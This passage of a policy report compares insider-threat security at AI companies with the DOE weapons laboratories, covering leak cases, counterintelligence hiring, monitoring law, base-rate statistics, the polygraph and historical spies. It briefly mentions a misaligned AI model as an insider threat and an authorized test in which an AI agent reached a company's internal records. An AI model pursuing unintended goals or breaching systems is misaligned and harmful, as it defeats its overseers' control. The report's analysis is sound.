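Linwei Ding's case at Google shows how someone can get past such tools. According to his indictment, Ding pasted confidential material into the Notes app on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. In December 2023, while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work. Google had questioned him that month about newer uploads, and he had signed a statement that he had deleted the files. It searched his older activity only after learning that he had presented his own start-up to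 investors in Beijing. Evidence in Google's logs helped convict Ding, but for more than a year after his first upload no alert had led anyone to investigate.

File monitoring could not have detected the recorder at OpenAI, because a device that only draws power from a USB port need not touch the company's network. Dellinger (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model*, reports that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the accused engineer, had mixed with senior Saudi officials. These contacts do not show that he was spying, but a cleared employee of a weapons laboratory would have had to report them, and a security team could then have considered them alongside his visits to the conference room.

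Companies have started to use AI in these investigations. Anthropic's advertisement requires investigators to use its own Claude and Claude Code to work faster, according to Huxiu. *OpenAI's Hidden Recorder Case* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that AI also helped investigators in the recorder case. *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* (Tom's Guide) describes the use of AI on both sides of the case.

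Language models could change leak investigations more than spy hunts. An investigator who wants to know how a journalist learned of an unreleased product usually starts with a list of everyone who opened the relevant document, which may include hundreds of people. A model with access to the company's documents and chats could compare them with the published article, find the version with the same details and suggest who had seen it, and it could do this for every article. Reading thousands of private messages used to take too much work to be worthwhile, which protected staff more than most written policies did. The companies have not published how often their models suggest the wrong person, although mistakes matter a great deal when almost everyone under suspicion is innocent.

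AI agents also make logs harder to interpret. When an employee lets an agent work under their account, unusual downloads may be the agent's choice rather than the employee's. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leave specific measures against it to later versions of their SL5 draft. For human staff, they propose closer monitoring as access increases, from periodic checks at the lowest sensitivity level to intensive monitoring of everything custodians do on compartmented systems.

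### Investigators from the FBI and CIA

OpenAI has recruited from the FBI and CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became the company's global head of corporate security in August 2025. Constantin reports that Anthropic's recruits from US intelligence work in "internal risk" roles, watching the company's own staff. The better-known appointees are further from daily monitoring. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

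The most widely quoted hiring figures come from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, and cover jobs in counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spies. Reuters compiled them in a report of 12 November 2026, and Ma (2026) repeated them two days later in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
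| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not reported | Not reported | 16 |

Ma describes the numbers as people hired, while Huxiu uses a Chinese word for recruitment that could include jobs still open. Revelio builds its data from sources such as online professional profiles and job advertisements, so these are estimates, not the companies' own staff counts. The numbers may also include people who never investigate colleagues. Anthropic's threat intelligence engineers track foreign hacking groups, and Huxiu treats that job as part of the same recruitment drive. So the number of new staff who watch employees is probably smaller than the totals in the table.

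Recruitment more than doubled in a year at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so Anthropic's 33 recruits for 2026 would cost between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year if all of them fell in that range. That is at least twice what DOE spent on its insider threat program office. This somewhat overstates the difference, because DOE's figure omits the Analysis and Referral Center and the security staff at each laboratory. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of experienced people. The agencies that trained these investigators, including those that protect the weapons laboratories, will have to compete with these salaries.

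### What a company may look for

Executive Order 13587 bars agencies from using their insider threat programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. No AI company is known to have adopted this limit. If the Los Alamos engineer had copied the files for DOE's inspector general, in a way the law allows, the program would not be allowed to pursue him for it. An analyst may not know why he copied the files when the alert arrives, and GAO's findings on training suggest that some analysts may not know the rule. But the engineer or his lawyer can cite the rule, and an inspector general can investigate a breach.

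A company can start an inquiry without a threat to national security. It can use the same staff and software to look for a spy, an engineer taking code to a competitor, or whoever told a reporter about a product launch. It has a legitimate interest in all three, because a leak can destroy a trade secret or move the company's share price. But a leak may also embarrass executives without harming anyone else, and the executives decide whether to investigate. In one leak inquiry that ended in dismissals, OpenAI's security team opened three researchers' personal phones and found traces of disappearing messages to an outside researcher, according to Huxiu.

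Companies can also treat outsiders as threats. The American Prospect reports, from job postings and interviews with senior security officials, that Anthropic is building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Its staff follow activists near executives and protests near its property, and try to predict incidents, sometimes reporting people to the police before any crime has occurred. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Security teams normally protect executives from violence, but a team that also tracks the company's outside critics may find it hard to treat critical employees differently.

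Monitoring seems to get weaker towards the top of a company. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security had recruited. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think that company secrets were compromised. Huxiu quotes a former head of security at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, as saying that 90% of companies ignore the risk of spies getting close to their executives, and a security recruiter as saying that security teams have no power to overrule executives. The director of Los Alamos, by contrast, holds a Q clearance and can lose it under the same guidelines as the laboratory's engineers.

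US law gives companies broad freedom to monitor their staff. An employer can generally read messages on its own systems if staff have consented, and employees usually consent in their contracts. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. California's privacy law requires large companies to tell employees what categories of personal information they collect and why, but a company can give "security" as the reason for most of them. California also restricts employers' demands for access to employees' personal social media, except in misconduct investigations. Staff in London or Zurich have somewhat stronger protection, because data protection law there requires monitoring to be proportionate to its purpose.

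According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but it did not describe any limits on them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published who must approve reading an employee's private messages, how long investigators keep records about someone they have cleared, or whether that person learns of the inquiry. They also have not explained whether investigators must stop if they learn that an employee was talking to a regulator.

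Like the questionnaires in the SL5 draft, these records would attract hackers. In an authorized test, an AI agent run by the security firm Cathedral went through outside suppliers' software and needed less than 12 hours to reach Anthropic's meeting notes, employees' pay and internal messages about its most advanced models. According to Huxiu, Anthropic said the test reached a limited number of systems and did not touch model weights or code.

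Companies have a good reason to hide the exact thresholds that trigger an alert, but much less reason to hide their rules about approval, record keeping and protected reports. The government has published its 26 standards, and GAO published a list of the ones DOE had failed to meet.

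## The odds of finding a rare hostile insider

An alert about an engineer at Los Alamos or Anthropic is only a reason to look at that person more closely. How often a flagged engineer turns out to be hostile depends partly on the quality of the monitoring software, but much more on how rare hostile insiders are.

### Why most flags are wrong

The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait a test looks for, here the share of staff who are hostile insiders. The detection rate is the share of hostile insiders whom the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent staff whom it flags by mistake. These three numbers determine how many of the flagged people are really hostile:

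share of flags that are right = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

The first part of the formula counts the hostile people whom the test flags, and the part in square brackets counts everyone it flags.

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are hostile, a base rate of 0.1%. It screens them all with a test that flags 80% of hostile insiders and 10% of innocent staff. The test will flag about 4 of the 5 hostile insiders and about 500 of the other 4,995 people. Only 0.8% of the people flagged, or about one in 126, will be hostile. The vendor could still truthfully call the test 90% accurate, because it classifies about 4,500 of the 5,000 people correctly.

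Catching all five hostile insiders would raise the share of correct flags to only 1%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but for half of the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only 4 of the 4,995 innocent people, or less than 0.1%.

The company could instead give everyone it has flagged a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test flags about 3 of the 4 hostile insiders caught by the first, along with 50 of the 500 innocent people. About one in 17 of these flags is correct, and the two tests together miss about two of the original five hostile insiders.

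Independence means that an innocent person who fails the first test is no more likely than anyone else to fail the second. In practice, the same circumstances often cause innocent people to fail both. For example, behaviour software could flag an engineer for working late to talk to family in Asia, and a check on foreign contacts could flag the same engineer for having family there. If the second test flagged half of the 500 innocent people rather than a tenth, 250 would still be under suspicion.

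| | Hostile insiders flagged (of 5) | Innocent staff flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| Two independent tests | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| Two tests with shared causes of error | 3 | 250 | 1.3% |

Five hostile insiders in 5,000 staff is probably an overestimate. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), a study for the Defense Department, counted 35 known American spies active in 1985, the peak year. The department had 4.3 million cleared people that year, or about 123,000 for every known spy. Some spies escaped notice, and an AI company's secrets may attract more attention than an average military clerk's. But even at ten times the 1985 rate, a company of 5,000 would have fewer than one spy on average, and only about one flag in 1,500 would be correct.

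### The 2003 polygraph study

Scientists have studied the polygraph more thoroughly than any other security test for this problem. It records breathing, sweating and cardiovascular activity during questioning, and an examiner infers from the record whether the person is lying. In 1999, the year Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, Congress ordered DOE to give polygraph tests to staff in its high-risk programs. The department then paid the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence.

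The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of which tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Only four resembled screening, in that they asked general questions after the incident, and one of them was a validation study of the test DOE used. Only one field study directly examined the screening of job applicants, and it was flawed.

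Questions about a specific incident are easier to answer than the general questions in a security screening. Someone knows whether he took a particular file home yesterday. But if an examiner asks a weapons scientist whether she has ever revealed classified information, she may not know whether a remark at a conference counts, and she may feel that she is lying when she is telling the truth.

The committee thought that even the 57 studies exaggerated the polygraph's accuracy. Volunteers in laboratory studies risked little by lying. In field studies, researchers often could not independently establish who had lied, and some examiners already knew the evidence against the person. The committee concluded that polygraphs do much better than chance in investigations of specific incidents, though they are far from perfect, and are almost certainly less accurate in screening.

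Polygraph errors may also affect some people more than others. The committee cited evidence that truthful people can react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty. That is a serious drawback at laboratories where Asian American staff already distrusted the investigators. Trained spies may be more likely to pass, because people can deliberately alter everything the polygraph measures. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a later Defense Department study, reports that Cuban intelligence gave two American recruits practice polygraphs in 1985.

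The committee illustrated the problem DOE would face with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supported. Examiners who count only strong reactions as signs of lying wrongly flag fewer loyal employees, but they also catch fewer spies than examiners who count weak reactions too.

| | Weak reactions count | Only strong reactions count |
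|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The committee called this an "unacceptable choice" for DOE and found the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. Its chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, said, "National security is too important to be left to such a blunt instrument", according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). Doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for people who test positive. The committee found no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

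Supporters of the polygraph put its accuracy at 80% to 90%, the Congressional Research Service (2007) reported. Even 90% accuracy is too low for screening. If the test caught 90% of spies and cleared 90% of loyal staff in the committee's example, 9 spies and 999 loyal employees would fail, so fewer than 1% of those who failed would be spies.

### How DOE uses the polygraph now

DOE did not accept the committee's advice at first, and in April 2003 it proposed to keep its testing program, citing the war in Iraq and the campaign against terrorism. Most commenters objected, and managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. The department changed course in its final rule, *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), which ended general polygraph screening of applicants and staff. Congress had ordered DOE to run a polygraph program, so it could not end testing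 entirely. The change reduced the number of people subject to testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

Under Part 709 of DOE's regulations, counterintelligence staff now review the files of people in the most sensitive jobs at least every five years. These include people who see Top Secret information more than twice a quarter. As the Code of Federal Regulations stood in August 2026, DOE could add a polygraph in these situations:

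- The review finds specific signs of a hidden relationship with a foreign power or of other hostile activity.
- Another agency requires the test before it will share its work or accept the person on assignment.
- DOE selects the person at random.
- Officials are investigating a particular incident with a possible foreign connection.

The pool for random polygraph tests is wider than the group that DOE reviews every five years, because it also includes administrators of classified computer systems and people who know how a nuclear weapon's use controls work. The questions cover spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks and unauthorized foreign contacts. DOE can waive the test for medical reasons, for national security, or because the person has passed another agency's test within five years. Someone who refuses a test about a specific incident normally loses access to the most sensitive material,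 and DOE reviews their clearance. Under the 2006 rule, officials may not dismiss people or deny them access solely because of a polygraph result.

The shift towards specific incidents makes sense mathematically as well as scientifically. If one of the 20 people with access to a document leaked it, the base rate is 5% instead of 0.1%. With the error rates from the AI company example, about 30% of those who fail would be guilty. Investigators who relied on the test alone would still accuse more innocent people than guilty ones, but they could reasonably look more closely at the two or three people who fail.

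No AI company is known to have considered using polygraphs. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using them for screening, but under strict conditions it lets an employer ask an employee to take one during an investigation of a specific theft or act of industrial espionage. California also forbids private employers to demand a test. The 1988 act lets the federal government test contractors' employees whose work involves Top Secret information, so a few AI company staff on classified contracts could face one.

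Political pressure could change the companies' position. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, about personnel vetting and the risk from staff with ties to China, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). If a company asked Congress for permission to use polygraphs, the 2003 study would be a strong argument against granting it.

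### What the known spies had in common

A test for future spies would have to detect traits that distinguish them from other staff. The Defense Department has spent decades looking for such traits in a database of Americans who spied, built from press reports, court records and other public sources. Herbig's 2017 study covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences from 1947 to 2015. The database leaves out spies who were never caught and cases that remain classified, so its results may not apply to the most skilled spies.

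Of the 209, 138 (about two-thirds) held a security clearance when they began, so they had passed the government's vetting. Another 62 had no clearance, and the status of the other nine is unclear from the sources. Of those without a clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access and 10 relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs. An AI company faces the same problem with former employees.

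The Defense Department studies do not count how many of the spies decided to spy only after being hired. Herbig and Wiskoff concluded from their 150 cases that very few people apply for clearances intending to spy. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, also thinks trusted employees more often turn later than hide their intentions when hired. But Herbig describes a Cuban official who recruited an American and then told him to look for government work with access to secrets. At least six of Herbig and Wiskoff's 150 spies obtained or kept a clearance while already spying, so vetting could miss even people who were active spies.

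Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an article for the Defense Security Service, explains why the decision usually comes later. A person needs an opportunity to betray secrets, a motive, a way to overcome their scruples and fear, and an event that pushes them to act. The job supplies the opportunity, and the other conditions can develop over years. The CIA's *Psychology of Espionage*, which draws on a project that interviewed more than 40 imprisoned spies, similarly finds that personality, personal crisis and opportunity reinforce one another. Herbig and Wiskoff found a divorce, bereavement or similar upheaval shortly before the spying in 41 of their 150 cases, but cautioned that most people experience some upheaval in any eight-month period.

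Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209 people in Herbig's study. Loyalty to another country or cause came next, with 52, followed by resentment, usually over treatment at work, with 27. Nineteen mainly wanted to please someone, and coercion drove only five, all of whom began spying before 1980. Among those who began in 1990 or later, money was the motive for 25 and loyalty to another country or cause for 24. The coders inferred these motives from public accounts, and caught spies have reasons to present themselves favourably.

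As a test for spies, the Adjudicative Guidelines have the same weakness as the test at the imaginary AI company. At least one of the problems they list was present in 80% of Herbig and Wiskoff's spies, the same share that the company's test caught, but debts, heavy drinking and relatives abroad are common among honest people too. Even if only one cleared person in ten had such a problem, at a base rate of one spy in a thousand the guidelines would flag more than a hundred innocent people for every spy they flagged. Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that these problems cannot predict espionage.

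### What screening can still achieve

The Congressional Research Service notes that some people who doubt that the polygraph detects lies still think it useful, and one can defend other kinds of screening in the same way. The most familiar defence is deterrence. Heuer lists fear of being caught among the things that stop people from betraying secrets, and the National Research Council committee thought that polygraph testing probably deters some violations. The committee judged that random tests would deter more than scheduled ones, which is why DOE kept random testing.

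Nobody has measured how many people testing deters from spying, because those who decide against it do not appear in a database. Deterrence also depends on people believing that the test works, and anyone can now read the study that undermined that belief. The real risk of arrest may be a better deterrent. According to Heuer, of the Americans arrested for espionage or attempted espionage over two decades, counterintelligence operations caught 26% before they had passed any secrets. Many spies volunteer by contacting a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches embassies. An AI company cannot do that, so it depends on the government to tell it when an employee contacts one.

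Admissions during interviews are more valuable than test results because investigators can check them. If a researcher admits that she keeps design notes at home, a search can confirm it, but a jump in her heart rate gives investigators nothing to check. The committee accepted that polygraph tests probably produce more admissions. But it warned that the tests would detect only a small proportion of serious violators who did not confess, and it found no agency with clear, settled criteria for judging the answers. Someone who carelessly mishandled a file is much more likely to confess than a trained spy. Companies can also get many admissions from ordinary interviews, especially if staff trust them not to dismiss people for minor mistakes.

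Officials who apply the Adjudicative Guidelines can reply that they are looking for people vulnerable to pressure or bribery, not for spies. The evidence for this approach is stronger on money than on blackmail. Debts contributed to the willingness to sell secrets in 58 of Herbig and Wiskoff's 150 cases, while coercion was rare. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, an analysis of 148 cases from 1945 to 1998, found that coercion was a motive for only six of the 30 people recruited by foreign intelligence services and for none of the volunteers.

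Foreign relatives are a less reliable warning sign. Fischer found that 39% of the spies had them, a higher share than among cleared staff in general. But in most of those cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives were in or from friendly countries. The 39% figure would therefore be weak grounds for an AI company to refuse to hire anyone with family in China.

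Dismissing employees, or making them fear dismissal, can also lead them to spy. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, feared in 1984 that his next security review would uncover his debts and cost him his job, so he tried to sell secrets to the Soviet Union. The CIA fired Edward Lee Howard after he failed a polygraph, and he took revenge by spying. When employees already know valuable secrets, helping them with debts or moving them to less sensitive work may be better than dismissing them. Herbig and Wiskoff recommended spending more on continuing to assess trusted employees and less on initial vetting. That would also suit an AI company, provided its staff could report a problem without expecting to lose their jobs.

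An unreliable test is best used as an inexpensive first stage that leads only to a closer look. The committee recommended this for the polygraph, if agencies used it. An analyst who spent two hours on each of the 500 false alarms at the imaginary company would finish in about six months, which a large company can easily afford. Continuous monitoring costs more because the software judges the same people repeatedly. If it wrongly flagged 1% of staff each month, analysts would have to examine 600 false alarms a year.

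The closer look has to rely on different evidence. If software flags an engineer for downloading files at night, the analyst should check whether he had a deadline rather than run another program that also treats night work as suspicious. The committee thought combining different methods ought to improve detection, but found no serious research on doing so for security screening. The company must also protect people while it checks them. A false alarm harms the engineer if the company suspends him or tells his manager he is under suspicion before the check is finished.

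Investigators can also place too much trust in people who pass, as the FBI did for a time with Wen Ho Lee. At the imaginary company, one of the five hostile insiders passes the first test. That person would become more dangerous if the company relaxed its other precautions for everyone who passed.

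## Insiders the weapons laboratories missed

All the known spies at wartime Los Alamos had official permission to work there. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer each gave the Soviet Union secrets from the atomic bomb project, and security staff suspected none of them at the time. Carr and McGehee judge in *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful.

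| Spy | Job at Los Alamos | When the US government identified him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist on the British team | 1949 | Nearly ten years in a British prison |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist | 1950 | Never charged |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | 1950 | Nearly ten years in a US prison |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician | 1955 | Had already fled; died in Moscow in 2015 |

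### The four wartime spies

Screening failed first in the Fuchs case. He was a communist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, where he joined the atomic bomb project in 1941. MI5, the British security service, had doubts about him. He was cleared anyway after Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him, vouched for him, according to Kassimeris and Price's *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (2023). When Britain sent Fuchs to the United States in late 1943, the Americans accepted its assurance that he could be trusted and made no "further inquiry", according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The FBI had agreed in April 1943 not to investigate anyone on the project unless military intelligence asked, and according to its file on Fuchs, the Army never asked about him or any other member of the British team.

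Officials had another chance to catch Fuchs in 1947, when he needed a new US clearance for a visit. They granted it 16 days after a British official requested it by letter, without asking the FBI to investigate him. In the FBI's view, the new Atomic Energy Act required them to ask. The FBI later found Fuchs's name on a captured German list of communists and in the notebook of a suspect in a Canadian spy case.

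Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, the British research centre where Fuchs led theoretical physics, raised doubts about him in late 1946. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for their communist connections, while Fuchs kept his job. American codebreakers exposed him through a project called Venona. They decoded Soviet cables about a spy who had passed on a particular document in 1944, and in August 1949 the FBI obtained the document and saw that its author was "K. Fuchs". MI5 interviewed him several times before his arrest in February 1950, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article by British government historians.

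Access limits did little to restrict what Fuchs learned because Los Alamos gave staff scientists more freedom than it gave technicians. He attended meetings that covered several divisions' work. He had also helped design the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so he knew how to make the bomb's material as well as the bomb. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two scientists who had worked in Canada advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months.

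Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League in 1938, at 16. The Army either missed this or thought it unimportant in a machinist. He was supposed to know only about the moulds for the bomb's explosive charges, but he learned far more. He gave a Soviet courier sketches and a list of colleagues who might agree to spy. The same courier had served Fuchs, and Fuchs's description of him to the FBI led investigators to Greenglass.

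Officials failed to act on warnings about Seborer, although the warnings concerned his politics, not spying. He left Los Alamos in 1946 and later worked on sonar for the Navy. In August 1949 his commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk, but three weeks later a loyalty board overturned the recommendation and asked for more investigation. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) describes what happened next. Seborer moved to another Navy office, where an officer who remembered him reported him again, and he resigned in June 1951. A month later he sailed for Europe with his brother, his sister-in-law and her mother, and they settled in the Soviet bloc. The FBI had no hint that he was a spy until an informant in the American Communist Party heard about it in 1954 and 1955. Even then, the FBI limited its inquiries to protect the informant.

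The loyalty board had no evidence of espionage, though its decision looks foolish in hindsight. Dismissing everyone with communist friends or relatives would also have punished the many innocent Americans who had such connections in the 1930s and 1940s.

Access limits seem to have worked better on Seborer than on Fuchs. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) disputes a New York Times article that ranked Seborer's knowledge above that of the other spies. Seborer probably knew the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators and the general idea of the design, but nothing about enriching uranium or producing plutonium. This is inferred from his job, since no known document shows what he handed over. Carr, the laboratory's own historian, also notes that staff could leave safes open if an authorized person was watching them, so the limits depended on colleagues paying attention.

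Theodore Hall was 19 in 1944 and the youngest scientist on the Manhattan Project, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. He had little adult history for investigators to check. Codebreakers later identified him as a spy, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and prosecutors could not use the decoded cables in court without revealing to Moscow that the United States was reading them. The government published the cables in 1995.

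Wartime security staff caught about 1,500 people for minor breaches while the spies went unsuspected, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve*. A page of the Manhattan Project's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists publicized, praises the "skill and ingenuity" of many of the agents assigned to espionage. At Oak Ridge, the Army gave a top-secret clearance to George Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence had trained before sending him to the United States, according to the Nuclear Museum.

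MI5 overreacted to Fuchs's arrest. On the day the news broke, it applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several atomic scientists. It had already opened Peierls's letters for four months in 1947 and tapped his telephone in 1949, and had found little beyond a Russian wife and a visit to the Soviet Union in 1937. Kassimeris and Price found that the surveillance of Fuchs's closest colleagues lasted for years and that the suspicion damaged the careers of innocent scientists.

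### Lee, Mascheroni and Lookman

In January 1985 Peter Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, told scientists in Beijing about classified work using lasers to simulate small nuclear explosions. No one at the laboratory learned of it for more than ten years. Lee moved to the defence contractor TRW, and in 1997 he gave lectures in China that touched on his research into detecting submarines by radar. He told TRW the trip was a holiday. He admitted both disclosures to the FBI that year. He pleaded guilty to passing on the laser information and lying about the 1997 trip, and a judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house, a fine and community service. By then the government had declassified much of the laser information, which weakened its case.

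The weak point in Lee's case was that the laboratories relied on travellers' own accounts to check on staff who went abroad. *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for President Clinton, called the laboratories' debriefings of returning scientists "perfunctory and sporadic".

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni's clearance had ended long before his crime. Los Alamos laid him off in 1988, and he spent the next two decades trying to persuade Congress to fund his design for a fusion laser. In 2008 he began dealing with an FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official, and he wrote a 132-page coded document on how Venezuela could build nuclear weapons. Venezuela's government was not involved. Mascheroni pleaded guilty in 2013 and received five years in prison. His wife, who still worked at the laboratory when the dealings began,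 received a year and a day.

Neither screening nor monitoring could have stopped Mascheroni, because he was relying on what he remembered. Earlier attention to his grievance might have helped, although very few embittered former employees offer to build a bomb for a foreign state. The FBI stopped him before he reached a real buyer.

A court put Turab Lookman on probation for lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. His case shows how much vetting depends on people telling the truth. Prosecutors charged him with giving false answers on a questionnaire, to a counterintelligence officer and to a background investigator, but did not accuse him of passing on secrets. Repeated questioning failed to get a true answer from him, though his lies gave prosecutors a crime they could prove once they had learned the truth from another source.

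### The Rudman panel and a new agency

President Clinton ordered a security review on 18 March 1999, ten days after Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee. Former senator Warren Rudman led the panel, which interviewed more than 100 witnesses in 90 days and concluded that DOE had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever seen.

The panel's examples were mostly about neglect. One weapons laboratory gave Q clearances to more than 2,000 people who did not need classified information, and some DOE staff held clearances only to shorten their walk from the car park. DOE's records listed four classified documents as assigned to an employee who had been dead for 11 months. At one site, staff took 45 months to repair a doorknob that had stuck open and let people into sensitive areas. In 1986 inspectors warned that a user at one laboratory could move secret files to the open part of a computer system undetected.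 Wen Ho Lee did something close to this in the 1990s.

DOE had spent heavily on protection against armed attack, and Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for every armed guard. But over a decade the department cut overall security spending by about a third, while annual visits by foreign scientists to key weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900. In 1997 it spent $2.3 million of the $3.7 million it had budgeted for counterintelligence.

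The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board blamed the laboratories' security failures on an arrogant scientific culture and a confused chain of command. Many officials told the panel that physicists resented rules written by administrators who did not understand their work. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, they answered, "It depends." Sandia reported to nine DOE security offices. The department had nine secretaries in 22 years, so anyone who disliked a reform could wait for the next secretary to drop it.

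The panel was less certain about how much spying this had allowed. It found solid evidence of only sporadic penetration by foreign intelligence services, and it complained that politicians had treated possible damage as probable disaster. It also wanted foreign scientists to keep visiting, because some had made contributions nobody else could. Its evidence on culture came largely from interviews and earlier critical reports. Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford later suggested that its account may be harsher than the record justifies.

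The panel proposed either a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE or a fully independent one. Congress chose the first, and in October 1999 it created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now oversees the three laboratories. Clinton signed the law but told the Secretary of Energy to run the new agency himself, which undid much of the separation Congress wanted. The agency opened in March 2000 and had no administrator of its own until June. In 2014 another panel appointed by Congress concluded that the reform had failed. GAO's 2023 audit of the insider threat program found responsibility split between two DOE offices, much the same confusion Rudman had described.

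Rudman's panel had warned that reorganization would not be enough, because security would depend mostly on the attitudes of the people who worked at the laboratories each day, and the first test of this came within weeks.

### Missing drives, imaginary disks and files in a mobile home

On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to a vault to secure two hard drives and could not find them. The drives held information that emergency teams would use to disarm a nuclear weapon. The laboratory took more than three weeks to tell DOE. In mid-June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, in an area investigators had already searched. The FBI questioned staff and polygraphed some of them, but it never established who had moved the drives, and prosecutors charged nobody. Rudman said the incident showed how little DOE had done about his panel's recommendations, according to Nextgov's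 *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

Access controls failed because people who could enter the vault did not have to sign for what they took. The response also failed, because three weeks would have given a thief ample time to copy the drives and leave the country. Most likely, somebody misplaced the drives and secretly returned them for fear of punishment. If so, the harsh treatment of security lapses after Wen Ho Lee's dismissal may have made this one harder to resolve.

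Four years later the laboratory made the opposite mistake, reporting the loss of two classified computer disks that had never existed. An inventory in July 2004 listed the disks as missing, and the same month a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Pete Nanos, a retired admiral, stopped almost all work at Los Alamos and publicly blamed staff who ignored the rules. Some work did not restart until early 2005. Investigators later found that staff had created bar-code labels for the disks but had never made the disks, and that the inventory had counted the labels.

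The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost about $120 million, and NNSA estimated about $370 million. Even the lower figure would have funded DOE's insider threat program office for 40 years at its recent budget. The laboratory had dismissed several employees before it knew whether anything was missing. Nanos could not have been sure in July that the apparent loss was an error, and after 2000 he had good reason not to wait three weeks. But he could have closed the affected vaults and checked the inventory first, without stopping unrelated research.

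In October 2006, local police investigating a drug case found classified documents in a mobile home near Los Alamos. Jessica Quintana, a 22-year-old hired by a contractor to scan old weapons records, had taken home more than 200 printed pages and several hundred more documents on portable drives. She said she had wanted to catch up on her work. DOE's inspector general found that the laboratory had left open computer ports that it should have blocked. Quintana pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. DOE proposed fines of $3.3 million against the laboratory's past and present operators, and the Secretary of Energy forced out the head of NNSA.

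Quintana had a Q clearance, so the safeguards that failed were the technical ones. Los Alamos had spent years and a lot of money on tracking removable disks after 2004, and she got around the system with an ordinary portable drive. Monitoring did not catch her either. Police found the classified material while looking for something else.

### Which lessons apply to AI companies

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects mistakes like these from nuclear sites, armies, banks and casinos. Most of its ten lessons begin with "Don't assume". It warns managers not to assume that insider problems happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve them, or that staff will follow the rules.

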